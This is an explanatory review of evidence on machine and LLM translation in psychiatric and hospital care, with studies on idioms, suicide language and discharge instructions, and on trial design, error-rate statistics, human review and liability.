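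Each patient had two interviews. In one, an English-speaking psychiatrist asked questions through a human interpreter. In the other, a Spanish-speaking researcher interviewed the patient on video, and an app built at the University of California, Davis transcribed the recording and added English subtitles. A psychiatrist watched the subtitled video later, so they could not ask the patient what a strange phrase meant. Two bilingual researchers corrected the transcripts, marked the patients' figurative expressions and judged whether each translation was accurate.

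| Average across six patients | Human interpreter | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words per minute of interview | 45.8 | 90.0 |
| Figurative expressions per minute | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Figurative expressions translated accurately | 52% | 30% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The 95% confidence interval implied by the reported test statistic runs from 14 percentage points in the software's favor to 58 in the interpreters' favor, so the sample of six patients was too small to show which was more accurate.

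In one of the paper's examples, a patient used a Spanish phrase that means roughly "I lose my mind" but literally translates as "I peel away my head". A psychiatrist who saw the literal translation might suspect a delusion about the body.

Tougas and colleagues concluded that AI interpretation was not accurate enough for clinical use. They also argued that patients simplify and shorten what they say when they speak through an interpreter. Some of the threefold difference in the table arises because the interpreter's turns take up much of the interview, which leaves the patient less time to talk. Per 1,000 words, patients used about 6.8 figurative expressions without an interpreter and 4.4 with one, or about one and a half times as many. They therefore do seem to have spoken more plainly through an interpreter, but by less than the table suggests.

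Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of what the psychiatrist received. An hour of subtitled video would contain about 11 figurative expressions translated correctly and 26 translated wrongly, while an hour with an interpreter would contain about six of each. The subtitles conveyed more of the patient's imagery correctly but also contained many more errors.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the app predates current LLMs and many of its errors began in speech recognition. Its accuracy was 20% for in-person interviews and 40% for Zoom interviews, where people paused longer and used shorter phrases. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model.

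### Idioms of distress and a newer model

The closest recent test used short written phrases instead of interviews. For *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected 247 answers, in 11 languages spoken in India, to a question about a person's mood over the past two weeks. Each answer expressed depression, normal mood, euphoric mania or dysphoric mania, in which the person is agitated and unhappy.

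The researchers translated the phrases into English in several ways. An algorithm then sorted the translations into four groups by similarity of meaning. If the translations had preserved the moods, the four groups should have matched those moods.

When bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases, 81% ended up in the right group, compared with 80% when Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them. On a combined score where 0 means random grouping and 1 means perfect grouping, the psychiatrists' translations scored 0.62, Gemini's scored 0.60, and those of a dedicated translation service for Indian languages scored only 0.11. The researchers had told Gemini to preserve emotional content, but the prompt alone does not explain its success, because Sarvam-M, another LLM given similar instructions, also scored 0.11.

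This is encouraging, but a model could score well on the test by tidying patients' language in the way that worries psychiatrists. If it turned every sad idiom into "I feel depressed", the algorithm could easily sort the phrases, but the psychiatrist would lose the patient's own description. Mental health professionals also supplied most of the phrases, and they may have remembered typical answers more readily than puzzling ones. More than half of the phrases were in Bengali or Hindi, and only four each were in Manipuri and Punjabi.

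### Korean psychiatric notes and their English translations

Kim and colleagues tested an open-source LLM on 200 notes from a Korean hospital's emergency department, 50 each for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorders. The model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, translated each note into English. It then read the Korean and English versions separately, listed five clues to the diagnosis and chose the two most likely of the four conditions.

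Three of the researchers compared the translations with the originals and found about 2.1 errors per 250 words, counting misinterpretations, omissions and additions. They judged that none of the errors would change the diagnosis. The model's first choice was correct for 74.5% of the English notes and 59% of the Korean ones. About 13% of the clues it drew from the English notes contained information that was not in the notes, compared with 30% for the Korean notes.

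A translation cannot contain more true information about a patient than the original. The model did better in English because it processes English better, so the improvement is not evidence that the translations were complete. But the study shows that enough information remained for this model to choose among four broad diagnoses. The model's accuracy was similar for notes with few translation errors and notes with more.

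The study provides little evidence about translating patients' own speech. Psychiatry residents had written the notes in standard terminology, and professors had checked them. A doctor had therefore interpreted the metaphors, pauses and confused sentences before the software processed the notes. Kim and colleagues also warn that the model may have turned idiomatic phrases into more explicit English, which would have made the diagnosis easier for it.

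An unchanged diagnosis is also a low standard for judging a translation. In one note, the model translated "mother" as "grandmother". If the sentence had been about the mother's bipolar disorder, the mistake would have understated the patient's inherited risk but might not have changed the diagnosis.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* checked a much newer model by translating Romanian cases into English and back. It found true mismatches in only three of 1,048 cases, all involving missing test scores. However, these texts were also clinical notes, and backtranslation can hide errors.

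*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 tended to rate depression as slightly more severe when working in English than in Chinese. The pattern held when the researchers changed translators. A hospital that uses an LLM to screen translated messages could therefore get different results in different languages even if every translation is accurate.

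### Language about suicide

Schoene and colleagues used an older neural system to translate 50 English words and phrases related to suicidal thoughts into 200 languages. Native speakers from the general public checked the translations in five of the languages. They rated how much meaning remained on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.74 for Danish and 2.80 for Finnish. The Finnish raters thought that only about half of the translated phrases would occur in the context of suicidal thoughts.

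Some translations were grammatical but unnatural. The system translated "my suicide letter" literally into German, although Germans usually call it an *Abschiedsbrief*, or farewell letter. A patient would probably understand the literal version. Literal translation from German into English may be riskier, because a clinician who reads that a patient has written "a farewell letter" might miss the reference to suicide and think the patient is changing jobs.

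An example in *Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs* (2024) shows how backtranslation can hide a problem. An English post described a man who had died by suicide as having been "consumed by major Mental Depression". The Finnish translation replaced the depression with "bad mental health problems" and used a form of the verb "to eat" for "consumed". In the backtranslation, he had suffered from severe mental health issues, so an English reader would not have noticed the odd Finnish. An LLM classified the post's suicide risk correctly from the original and the backtranslation, but not from the Finnish. The translation did not necessarily cause this error, since the model may read Finnish less well.

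These studies tested isolated phrases and online posts. They did not test whether a clinician using a translation app would recognize that their patient was suicidal. The risk classifiers by Xie and colleagues cannot help with that either, because they assess English health articles before translation.

### What assessments ask of a human interpreter

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows the authorities to detain people in a psychiatric hospital. The decision usually involves two doctors and an approved mental health professional, most often a social worker, who must interview the person "in a suitable manner". Rodríguez-Vicente, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreter mediation in statutory mental health assessments*, explain that an interpreter in these assessments must convey legal terms and the powers of the professionals present, often in an emergency and among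 people who have never worked together. The interpreter may also have to interpret speech that illness has made hard to follow.

An interpreter can tell a psychiatrist that a patient's sentence made no sense in Somali either, or that a word does not exist. Translation apps do not normally add such comments. A hospital could instruct an LLM to preserve incoherent passages and mark them, but it is unknown whether the LLM would do so reliably.

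There is also little evidence about human interpreters. Rodríguez-Vicente and colleagues reviewed 44 documents and found no research that specifically examined interpreting in these assessments. There were more than 53,000 detentions in England and Wales in 2020–21. Official statistics do not record the language of the assessment or whether an interpreter took part, so nobody can use them to check whether interpreting, by a person or a machine, affects who is detained.

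Studies of ordinary psychiatric interviews show that untrained interpreters can make serious errors. *Effects of Interpreter Use on Quality of Mental Health Encounters* (Miao, 2025), a preliminary review, summarizes 17 studies but did not assess their quality. In one South African study of 13 psychiatric evaluations, health workers and household aides acting as interpreters made 57 errors. Of these, 26 were clinically significant, and all 26 made the patient seem more ill.

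Other errors described in the review could hide illness. A clinician asked whether a patient ever wanted to go to sleep and not wake up, and the interpreter asked about sleep instead. In another interview, the interpreter left the word "guilty" in English, where it sounded like the Punjabi word for swelling, and the patient replied that she felt no swelling. A translation app might have handled "guilty" correctly, so software could be safer than the untrained people who often interpret in practice.

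### Trust between patient and therapist

In the five-country interviews by Kreienbrinck and colleagues, participants found translation tools useful for simple matters such as a date of birth, but inadequate for emotional or complex conversations. One supporter in the Netherlands described how a single diacritical mark led someone to misread a question about religion as one about debt. A Romanian interpreter said some providers had decided to stop seeing patients without an interpreter because clearing up misunderstandings caused by the app took too long.

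Translation delays are a particular problem in therapy. A patient may cry while speaking, but the therapist learns what they said only after the app has finished, so the therapist's sympathetic expression comes too late or at the wrong moment. Kreienbrinck and colleagues found no research focused on how translation tools affect trust or the relationship between patient and therapist over time. Psychosocial staff in their survey used the apps less than nurses and paramedics did, so such research would have less experience to draw on.

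A human interpreter also changes the relationship, though not always for the worse. In a US study that Miao describes, 199 patients who used trained interpreters gave their bond with the clinician an average rating of 3.89, compared with 3.85 among 259 patients with bilingual clinicians. But participants in *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*, a study from Qatar, reported that an interpreter's presence could increase mistrust, particularly among patients with paranoia. An app might suit some of those patients better, but it could frighten others, such as someone who already believes that phones are recording them.

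The fear of being recorded can be reasonable rather than delusional. One participant in the Kreienbrinck interviews worried about people describing a rape through an app without knowing where the data would go. Patients would need to understand that risk before agreeing to use the app, and someone would have to explain it in their language.

### Consent, serious diagnoses and end-of-life conversations

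There is almost no direct evidence on machine translation in these conversations. The evidence on consent is mainly opinions and isolated accounts, such as that of the Russian-speaking caregiver who found Google Translate good enough for signing forms. A participant from China in the Kreienbrinck interviews feared that patients might agree to procedures without fully understanding the risks or alternatives. Valid consent depends on that understanding, and clinicians cannot tell from a signature or a nod whether the patient heard that a complication "may" happen or that it "will".

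The evidence on serious diagnoses is about what staff and patients prefer. Staff in Leiden often considered translation tools unsuitable for bad news, and surgical patients in Boston wanted a person when they were frightened. Neither study measured whether patients understood a diagnosis less well when a machine translated it.

End-of-life conversations have received even less attention. *INTERPRETing to increase access to PSYcho-oncology care (INTERPRET-PSY) for cancer patients* is the protocol for a pilot trial of counseling for 45 Mandarin-speaking cancer patients. The trial compares a bilingual counselor with two kinds of remote human interpreting and does not include translation software.

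Euphemisms are a danger in these conversations. "Comfort care" usually means treating a dying patient's symptoms without trying to cure the disease. A literal translation could sound like an offer of extra comfort alongside the existing treatment, and a family might agree to it without realizing that the patient is dying. Doctors can reduce this risk by saying plainly that the patient is going to die, but that may hurt more to hear from a synthetic voice.

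### What remains untested

With current translation software, researchers have yet to establish:

- whether psychiatrists reach the same diagnosis as they would through a qualified interpreter;
- how often clinicians miss suicidal thoughts;
- how the software affects the relationship between patient and therapist;
- whether its errors influence decisions about involuntary treatment;
- how well it handles psychiatric conversations in languages with little training text.

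*Managing Communication Challenges in Mental Health Care by Using Mobile Translation Apps* (Kreienbrinck, 2026) describes a pilot study of diagnosis in which 12 German-speaking clinicians would each interview a Turkish-speaking actor through an app called Mabel. Researchers would score each clinician's diagnosis and reasoning from 0 to 6. Recruitment was due to begin in May 2026.

The pilot has no comparison group with an interpreter, so it cannot show how much the app changes the diagnosis. The planned case is also based on depression, which is common enough for a clinician to guess. Clinicians who recognized depression might still miss psychosis or mania.

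Language coverage is a problem even for simple written information. *Multilingualism in mental health care* cites an evaluation in which Google Translate made critical errors when translating mental health information into Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. None of the psychiatric studies described here tested Somali or a Mayan language.

### The harm of waiting for an interpreter

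The lack of evidence is a reason for caution, but refusing to use translation software also has risks. Gartner, Mösko and colleagues (2024) report in *Barriers to use of interpreters in outpatient mental health care* that only a small proportion of outpatient psychotherapists offer therapy through interpreters. Without an app, many patients may realistically have to rely on a relative, wait a long time or go without therapy.

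Illness can go unnoticed when a family member interprets or nobody does. In a study summarized by Miao, 33% of patients with a trained interpreter reported psychological symptoms, compared with 14% when a family member interpreted and 12% when nobody did. Patients with a trained interpreter were also the most likely to report traumatic events, at 77%, compared with 46% with a relative and 55% with no interpreter. The groups may have differed in other ways, but people could easily be reluctant to describe torture or suicidal thoughts through their own child.

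In an invented example, ten of 100 patients are suicidal, and clinicians would identify eight of them through an interpreter, six through an app and two with no language help. The app would miss twice as many suicidal patients as the interpreter but half as many as no help, so its benefit depends on what it replaces. That benefit would disappear if clinicians trusted its translations so much that they stopped looking for an interpreter.

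In an emergency, a clinician using a translation app can reduce the danger by asking short, direct questions and requiring more evidence to rule out a risk than to act on one. If a patient says they want to die, the clinician should keep them safe while finding an interpreter, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed warning. If the patient says no, the clinician should not send them home based on that answer alone, because the app may have mistranslated the question, for example as one about sleep.

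## Studies that could justify relying on machine translation

A clinician who opens a translation app in an emergency is often choosing between the app and no help, but most accuracy studies compare the software with a professional. Software can perform worse than a professional and still be better than no help, so what a trial can prove depends largely on which comparison it makes.

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that routinely replacing qualified interpreters with AI would "normalize a lower standard of care" for patients who prefer another language. This viewpoint article in *JMIR AI* explicitly sets aside whether AI is better than no interpretation. In one of its examples, a patient describes chest tightness with an idiom. An interpreter would have asked what the patient meant, but the software translates the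 idiom as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests.

Elaine Khoong said in an interview with the UCSF Action Research Center that the alternative to an inaccurate machine translation is often a sheet in English. She cited studies in which fewer than 30% of outpatient settings had professional translations of care plans. She thinks refusing to use machine translation in low-risk situations is starting to do more harm than using it.

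The two positions overlap. Lopez Vera accepts AI as an aid when no interpreter is available, and Khoong still recommends professional translators where possible. The remaining dispute is about what hospitals will do once they own the software. A hospital might buy it for patients who would otherwise receive information only in English, then later use it in place of professional translators for other patients.

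Suppose 80% of patients with LEP understand professionally translated instructions, 72% understand machine-translated ones and 45% understand English ones. Suppose also that a hypothetical hospital currently gives professional translations to 60% of these patients and English instructions to the rest.

| Policy | Professional | Machine | English | Patients who understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 60% | 0% | 40% | 66% |
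| Machine translation for everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Machine translation only where there is no professional one | 60% | 40% | 0% | 77% |

A trial comparing machine translation for everyone with usual care would show a benefit of six percentage points, even though 60 of every 100 patients would get a worse translation than before. Lopez Vera's objection applies to that policy but not to the one in the last row. Researchers who use usual care as the comparison should therefore count how many patients receive a professional's help before and after the software is introduced.

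Comparisons with professional translators can also understate the benefit of machine translation, because raters who compare two finished texts don't account for delays in the professional version. A fair trial would count every patient assigned to professional translation, including those whose translated instructions arrived three days after they went home.

### Trials with patients and volunteers so far

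As of early December 2026, no randomized trial seems to have measured whether machine translation helps patients take their medicines correctly or avoid a return to the hospital. The closest is a London experiment with healthy volunteers. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, randomly assigned Bengali-reading adults with LEP to receive a booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer, translated either by a professional or by Google Translate. The main test was whether the volunteers understood that treatment could prolong life but not cure the disease.

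Ten of the 61 people who read the machine translation (16%) and nine of the 60 who read the professional translation (15%) understood this. But an independent assessment found 11 meaning-changing errors in the machine translation and one in the professional translation. Google's Bengali translation turned a statement that the medicine would kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to do so.

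The errors may still have done harm despite this result. Hardly anyone understood either version, so a bad translation could not have lowered understanding much further. Only 39% of the machine group and 48% of the professional group correctly answered the true-or-false question about a cure, while guessing would have produced 50% right answers. The sample was also small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in understanding runs from 12 points worse with the machine to 14 points better. Nobody received the booklet in English, so the experiment cannot show whether either translation helped.

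A week or two later, 91 of the volunteers attended a simulated consent consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Among those who had an English consent form, 35% understood the aim of treatment, compared with 60% of those whose form also had a professional Bengali translation. In a trial where patients had only the English form, an app could match an interpreter simply because most patients would not understand the aim of treatment with either.

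*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), a pilot study of 65 Spanish-speaking emergency patients, used the comparator Khoong prefers. The first 22 patients received routine discharge instructions, and the next 43 also received a translation by Claude Sonnet 3.5. A Spanish-speaking physician checked each translation within 24 hours. One translation had a clinically significant error, an ambiguous use of *conducción* for "driving". One error in 43 translations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

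The researchers interviewed 13 patients from the first group and 30 from the second about seven topics. On most topics, understanding was already high and did not differ significantly between the groups. It improved only for return precautions, the symptoms that should bring a patient back, where the median rose from 1 to 2 on a four-point scale (p = 0.009). This improvement is plausible because patients need the information after they have left the nurse who could explain it. But a standard correction for seven comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The groups also came from different periods, and many patients missed the interview.

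Other work has not yet produced decisive results. Kreienbrinck's pilot study of psychiatric diagnosis was due to finish collecting data in July 2026, but no findings seem to have been published. Monash Health is testing its tool in real consultations, in a network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, according to Lagonsin. The announcements describe no control group.

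Two registered US trials of discharge support measure outcomes that a machine translation trial could also use, though neither tests machine translation. *Tools to improve discharge equity* describes a pilot that measures recall of the main diagnosis, understanding on a 24-point scale, and returns to the hospital. TrialX's *Adapted Hospital Discharge Intervention* describes a randomized pilot, still recruiting, of extra teaching after discharge to reinforce the written instructions.

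### Understanding, adherence and return visits

Teach-back can serve as a trial outcome as well as a safety check. A bilingual assessor, not an app, would ask patients to explain their doses, warning signs and appointments in their own language. The assessor would compare the answers with the English original, without knowing which translation the patient had read.

Lopez and colleagues propose a simpler version that a hospital could run routinely. A clinician picks five key points from a discharge summary and turns them into open questions. A patient representative answers the questions after reading only the translation, and the team grades the answers against the English original. Such a test should score "I don't know" separately from a confident wrong answer, because a patient who is sure of the wrong dose will take it, while one who is unsure may phone the hospital.

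A trial could avoid the problem in the London experiment by including a group that gets the best available help, such as a professional translation that an interpreter goes through aloud. If even that group scored poorly, the researchers would know that the English text or the questions were too hard, and that a tie between the other groups meant little.

Understanding matters mainly because it affects what patients do. Pharmacy records can show whether they collected a medicine, and a bilingual caller can ask how they are taking it. Return visits are harder to interpret because a patient who understands the instructions about when to return may rightly come back sooner, so a better translation could increase visits. Reviewers would have to judge whether better instructions could have prevented each visit, without knowing the patient's study group.

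Trials that measure hospital use also need many patients. TrialX puts the share of discharged patients readmitted within 30 days at nearly 25%. A trial would need about 1,100 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 20%, and about 7,200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 23%.

Hospitals could randomize wards instead of patients, so that staff don't have to remember which patients they may use the tool with. *Improving In-Person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* reports a trial of this kind at the Mayo Clinic, in which an algorithm helped direct human interpreters to complex patients. The 35 units switched from standard care to the new system in random order, at 60-day intervals. This design, called a stepped wedge, gives every ward the tool eventually. The periods with the tool come mostly late in the trial, though, so if a machine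 translation supplier updates its model halfway through, wards that switch late will test different software from those that switched early.

### Comparing apps with interpreters

Researchers have already randomly assigned patients to different kinds of interpreting. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* describes a trial by Crossman and colleagues that compared telephone interpreters, in-person interpreters and bilingual doctors. Patients and clinicians agreed about the consultation equally often in all three groups. In another study, parents understood their child's diagnosis better with video interpreting than with telephone interpreting. A similar trial could add a translation app, with an interpreter listening in who could intervene if the app made a dangerous error.

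The researchers would need to record each interruption by the listening interpreter as a failure of the app, or the app would look safer than it would be without an interpreter. They should also check the interpreters' work, since *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* found that interpreters made clinically significant errors in 5% of passages.

In psychiatry, the natural outcome to measure is whether a patient gets the same diagnosis through an app as through an interpreter. Each patient could have two interviews with different psychiatrists, one using the app and one using an interpreter, in random order. Psychiatrists can disagree even when translation is perfect, so another group of patients should have both interviews through interpreters. If diagnoses matched for 75% of the interpreter-only group and 60% of the app group, the app would account for roughly 15 of the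 40 percentage points of disagreement in the app group.

Raw agreement can flatter an app when one diagnosis is common. If two psychiatrists each diagnosed depression in 80% of patients at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 75% would then give a kappa of only 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

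Testing with actors as patients is a safer start because researchers know the right diagnosis in advance. Kreienbrinck's pilot does this, and its results are meant to inform a larger trial. That trial could add a group with interpreters, cases of psychosis and mania, and an actor playing someone with no disorder. The last case would show whether garbled translations lead clinicians to diagnose illness in healthy people.

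### How many documents a safety claim needs

If reviewers find no harmful error in n documents, the true error rate p could still be as high as the value that solves this equation, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Carreras Tartak and colleagues found no significant error in the 100 Spanish documents they tested, but the true rate could still be about 3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 documents without finding a harmful error. If they found one, they would need about 4,700 documents in total. Even software with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half that rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 documents without a harmful error.

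Professional translators may not meet such a standard either, so a noninferiority study is often more sensible. The number of documents needed for each method is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected error rates of the machine and the professionals, and d is the margin. The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the machine noninferior to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of showing noninferiority if the two are equally good. If both have an error rate of 2% and the margin is one percentage point, n = 7.84 × 0.0392 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,100 documents per method.

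Each language needs its own sample, because Martos and colleagues found that a system close to professional quality in Spanish was far worse in Somali. If a reviewer took 15 minutes per translation, reviewing the 6,200 translations for one language would take 1,550 hours, or about 39 weeks of full-time work.

Researchers can reduce the number of documents needed by translating the same ones with both methods. If half of each method's errors fell in the same documents, about 1,600 documents would be enough. A higher error rate increases the number needed. At 12%, the rate for professionally translated Spanish documents in Seattle, a one-point margin would require about 16,600 documents per method.

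Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. With a baseline error rate of 2%, a margin of one percentage point allows a rate of up to 3%, or 100 more faulty sheets in every 10,000. That may be acceptable if patients would otherwise wait days for a translation, but may not be if a translator is free that afternoon.

Margins on rating scales are harder to judge because they don't refer to a number of patients. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o with professional medical interpreters on 53 instructions in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Both tools were noninferior on adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, with a margin of 0.5 points. The average severity score would fall by 0.5 if one translation in eight dropped from 5 (no effect)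 to 1 (harms the patient). The Seattle margin of 0.2 is equivalent to one in 20. Rates of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly, but 53 documents per language are far too few to rule out an important difference.

### Why a model update can void the result

An error rate applies only to the software version, prompt and kind of text that were tested. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), which reports the six-language test of ChatGPT-4o, gives the exact version, dated November 20, 2024. A clinician using a free phone app usually cannot tell which version is running or whether it has recently changed.

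New versions of a translation model are usually better on average, but they can make mistakes that older versions didn't. Suppose an old model made harmful errors in 20 of 1,000 documents, and an update corrects 15 of those documents but introduces harmful errors in five others. The total falls to ten, but staff who had learned where the old model failed would not expect the five new errors. The new version would also need its own 3,000 faultless documents, even if the old version had already translated that many without error.

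Lopez and colleagues recommend testing each changed model on stored documents before anyone uses it with patients, then trying it on a small scale, for example in one language for two weeks. Reviewers could skip any translation that is identical in the old and new versions, though few may be identical with an LLM because it rewords freely.

A small retest can reliably detect only a large increase in errors. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 documents a month and investigates if four or more contain a harmful error. If the error rate stayed at 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 14% of months. If the rate doubled to 4%, the hospital would have a 43% chance of missing the change in any one month.

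A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the version fixed for as long as a trial lasts, though its patients miss any improvements released in the meantime. Researchers could also test a procedure instead of a single version. For example, patients might receive translations from whichever model had most recently passed a set test, with a translator checking a fixed share of the translations. The result would apply to the whole procedure, so a model update would matter less as long as the test was strict enough.

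### Human review before better evidence exists

Hospitals do not have to wait for these trials if a translator corrects the machine's draft before the patient gets it. The Section 1557 rule already requires this for critical text. In the process Lopez and colleagues describe, the software writes a draft as soon as a staff member requests a translation. The translator opens it in the electronic health record, corrects it and approves the final version. If the hospital normally has a second translator check the work, it keeps that step. Outside companies can work the same way if their contracts let them edit a draft instead of translating from scratch.

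They advise starting with documents and languages that the software handles well, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries, and leaving difficult ones, such as Korean consent forms for surgery, to human translators. Correcting a poor machine draft can take longer than translating the document from scratch.

Brewster and colleagues timed the translation of hospital instructions that averaged 75 words. Editing a machine draft took 7.1 minutes on average, and translating from scratch took 16.8. At those rates, a translator could finish about 50 texts in six hours by editing, instead of 21. If 25 requests arrived each day, a translator working from scratch would fall four further behind daily, while one editing machine drafts would finish them all. Editing could therefore shorten the wait for a translation by much more than the ten minutes saved on each text.

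| Minutes per text | Editing a machine draft | Translating from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Somali editors spent less than half as long on each text as Spanish editors, which is worrying because the raw Somali drafts were among the worst and should have needed long editing, as the Armenian ones did. The edited Somali versions matched professional translations on meaning and severity but scored lower on adequacy and fluency, so the editors may have accepted sentences that they should have rewritten. With so few translators per language, the Somali editors may also just have been faster workers.

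The software itself is fairly cheap. Lopez and colleagues put the cost of renting one powerful graphics processor at about $4.74 an hour in May 2025, which comes to roughly $41,500 for a year of continuous use. Hospitals can instead pay per request for a service that stores no patient data, or share a system with other hospitals. Insurers do not reimburse the expense. Lopez and colleagues expect savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions to offset it, but no trial has yet shown such savings from machine translation.

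### Who answers for an error

With human review, the translator who approves a text is responsible for its accuracy. This partly addresses clinicians' fear that nobody would back them up, but hospitals may then blame translators for errors caused by rushed work. For example, a manager who sees that Somali drafts take four minutes might make that the target. The hospital should be responsible for the workload and the choice of languages, since translators control neither.

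Responsibility for unreviewed translations is much less clear. Kokorelias and colleagues note that it could fall on clinicians, hospitals, developers or regulators. They propose rules based on risk. AI could translate appointment notices after basic checks, and routine discharge instructions if staff verify the translation, use teach-back and record which tool they used. Consent, complex diagnoses, mental health and end-of-life conversations would require a professional interpreter. Clinicians who doubt that a patient has understood should stop and call an interpreter.

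Verification is the weak point for discharge instructions. Kokorelias and colleagues ask for a bilingual check only "if feasible", but a clinician who cannot read the language can verify little without one. The federal rule would also require a qualified translator for many of these documents. Some hospitals are setting their own categories for translation. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) includes a case study of how Children's Hospital Los Angeles defines "critical" and "non-critical" translation.

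### Turning corrections into evidence

Each reviewed document has a machine draft and a corrected version, so routine work can gradually produce the large samples needed to support safety claims. Lopez and colleagues recommend that hospitals log both versions, along with the model, language, document type, translator, editing time and whether the draft had a harmful error. After a year, a hospital could calculate how often translators had corrected a harmful error in one model's Spanish medication instructions.

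The log has two weaknesses as evidence. Translators change wording that was already correct, so someone has to separate dangerous errors from matters of taste. More seriously, the log omits every error the translator missed, so if a tired translator changes nothing, the software appears to have made no errors.

A second reviewer, working independently on a random sample, can help estimate the missing errors. If one reviewer finds A errors, another finds B, and they have m in common, the total is approximately:

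total errors ≈ A × B ÷ m

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 50. Together they found 46, so they missed about four, and the first reviewer alone missed about one in five. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers miss the same subtle errors, as they might with fluent mistranslations.

Hospitals may prefer to monitor translations with automatic scores because human reviewers are expensive. Lopez and colleagues suggest using such scores routinely and having translators examine a representative sample about once a month. One score, chrF++, measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the approved version, so a draft that lacks only the word "not" would still score highly. Researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz have been studying disagreements between automatic scores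 and human reviewers on Spanish discharge instructions.

The hospital can also use corrections to train a better model, but it must then test the new version. It must keep some documents out of the training data for this test, or the model may do well because it was trained on the answers.

Few hospitals could collect enough evidence alone. A hospital that reviewed 60 Spanish documents a week would reach 3,000 in about a year, but at two Somali documents a week it would take 29 years. Lopez and colleagues propose that hospitals pool anonymized documents and their approved translations. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* reports a related proposal from Stanford researchers for a central validation system modeled on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials. Small hospitals could then use the results without running their own studies. Hospitals would have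 to pool documents quickly enough to keep up with model updates, though, because a Somali sample that took three years to collect might come from a model nobody uses any more.

### Incident reports after deployment

Trials are too small to reveal rare but severe harm, so hospitals also need a way to detect harm after they start using the software. Ordinary incident reporting works badly because staff and patients seldom know that a translation was wrong. If 10,000 translations included 200 harmful errors and staff noticed and reported 1% of those errors, the hospital would receive two reports and might conclude that the software was very safe.

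A better system would have bilingual reviewers check a random sample of translations, whether or not anyone had complained. When a patient with LEP returned unexpectedly or had a medication error, investigators would routinely examine what the patient had read or heard. The hospital would need to have saved the text or recording and noted the tool and its version. Saving these records creates a privacy risk, which could deter the patients who most fear being identified.

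Hospitals should check that staff follow the system as well as record it. In one project in the pediatric emergency review, documentation of whether staff had used an interpreter rose from 10% to 76%, but use of telephone interpreters reached only 18.6%.

### Measuring trust without rewarding overreliance

The studies of patients' views that Lynch, Witt and Fernandez call for should not treat rising trust as progress in itself, because people may come to trust bad translations along with good ones. Researchers can separate the two by giving people translations whose quality bilingual experts have already judged, and counting how many of each kind they accept:

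discrimination = share of safe translations accepted − share of dangerous translations accepted

Suppose clinicians accept 90% of safe translations and 30% of dangerous ones, for a score of 0.60 (the first rate minus the second). After a training course, they accept 95% of safe translations and 60% of dangerous ones. Their trust has risen, but their score has fallen to 0.35. If 10 of every 100 translations are dangerous, the number of dangerous translations that reach patients has doubled from three to six. A trial should set a limit on that number in advance and count the course as a failure if the number exceeds the limit, even if clinicians are satisfied with the course.

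Clinicians' trust in a tool should also depend on the evidence for each language. If they become more willing to use it in Spanish, where it does well, and less willing to use it in Somali, they have learned something useful, even if their average trust is unchanged.

Another experiment could separate distrust of machines from distrust of errors. Raters in the 53-document comparison often mistook machine translations for professional ones, so researchers could show patients the same text, randomly labeled as translated by a person or as translated by a machine and checked by a translator. If patients rejected the text more often under the machine label, better accuracy alone would not earn their trust. If they overlooked an obvious mistake because they thought a person had translated the text, they would be relying too much on human translators as well.

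Patients who cannot read the original have little chance of spotting an error in a fluent translation, so a trial should not judge them mainly on how well they tell correct translations from incorrect ones. It could record whether they know how to reach an interpreter, and whether they call one when an instruction seems odd or conflicts with what the nurse told them.
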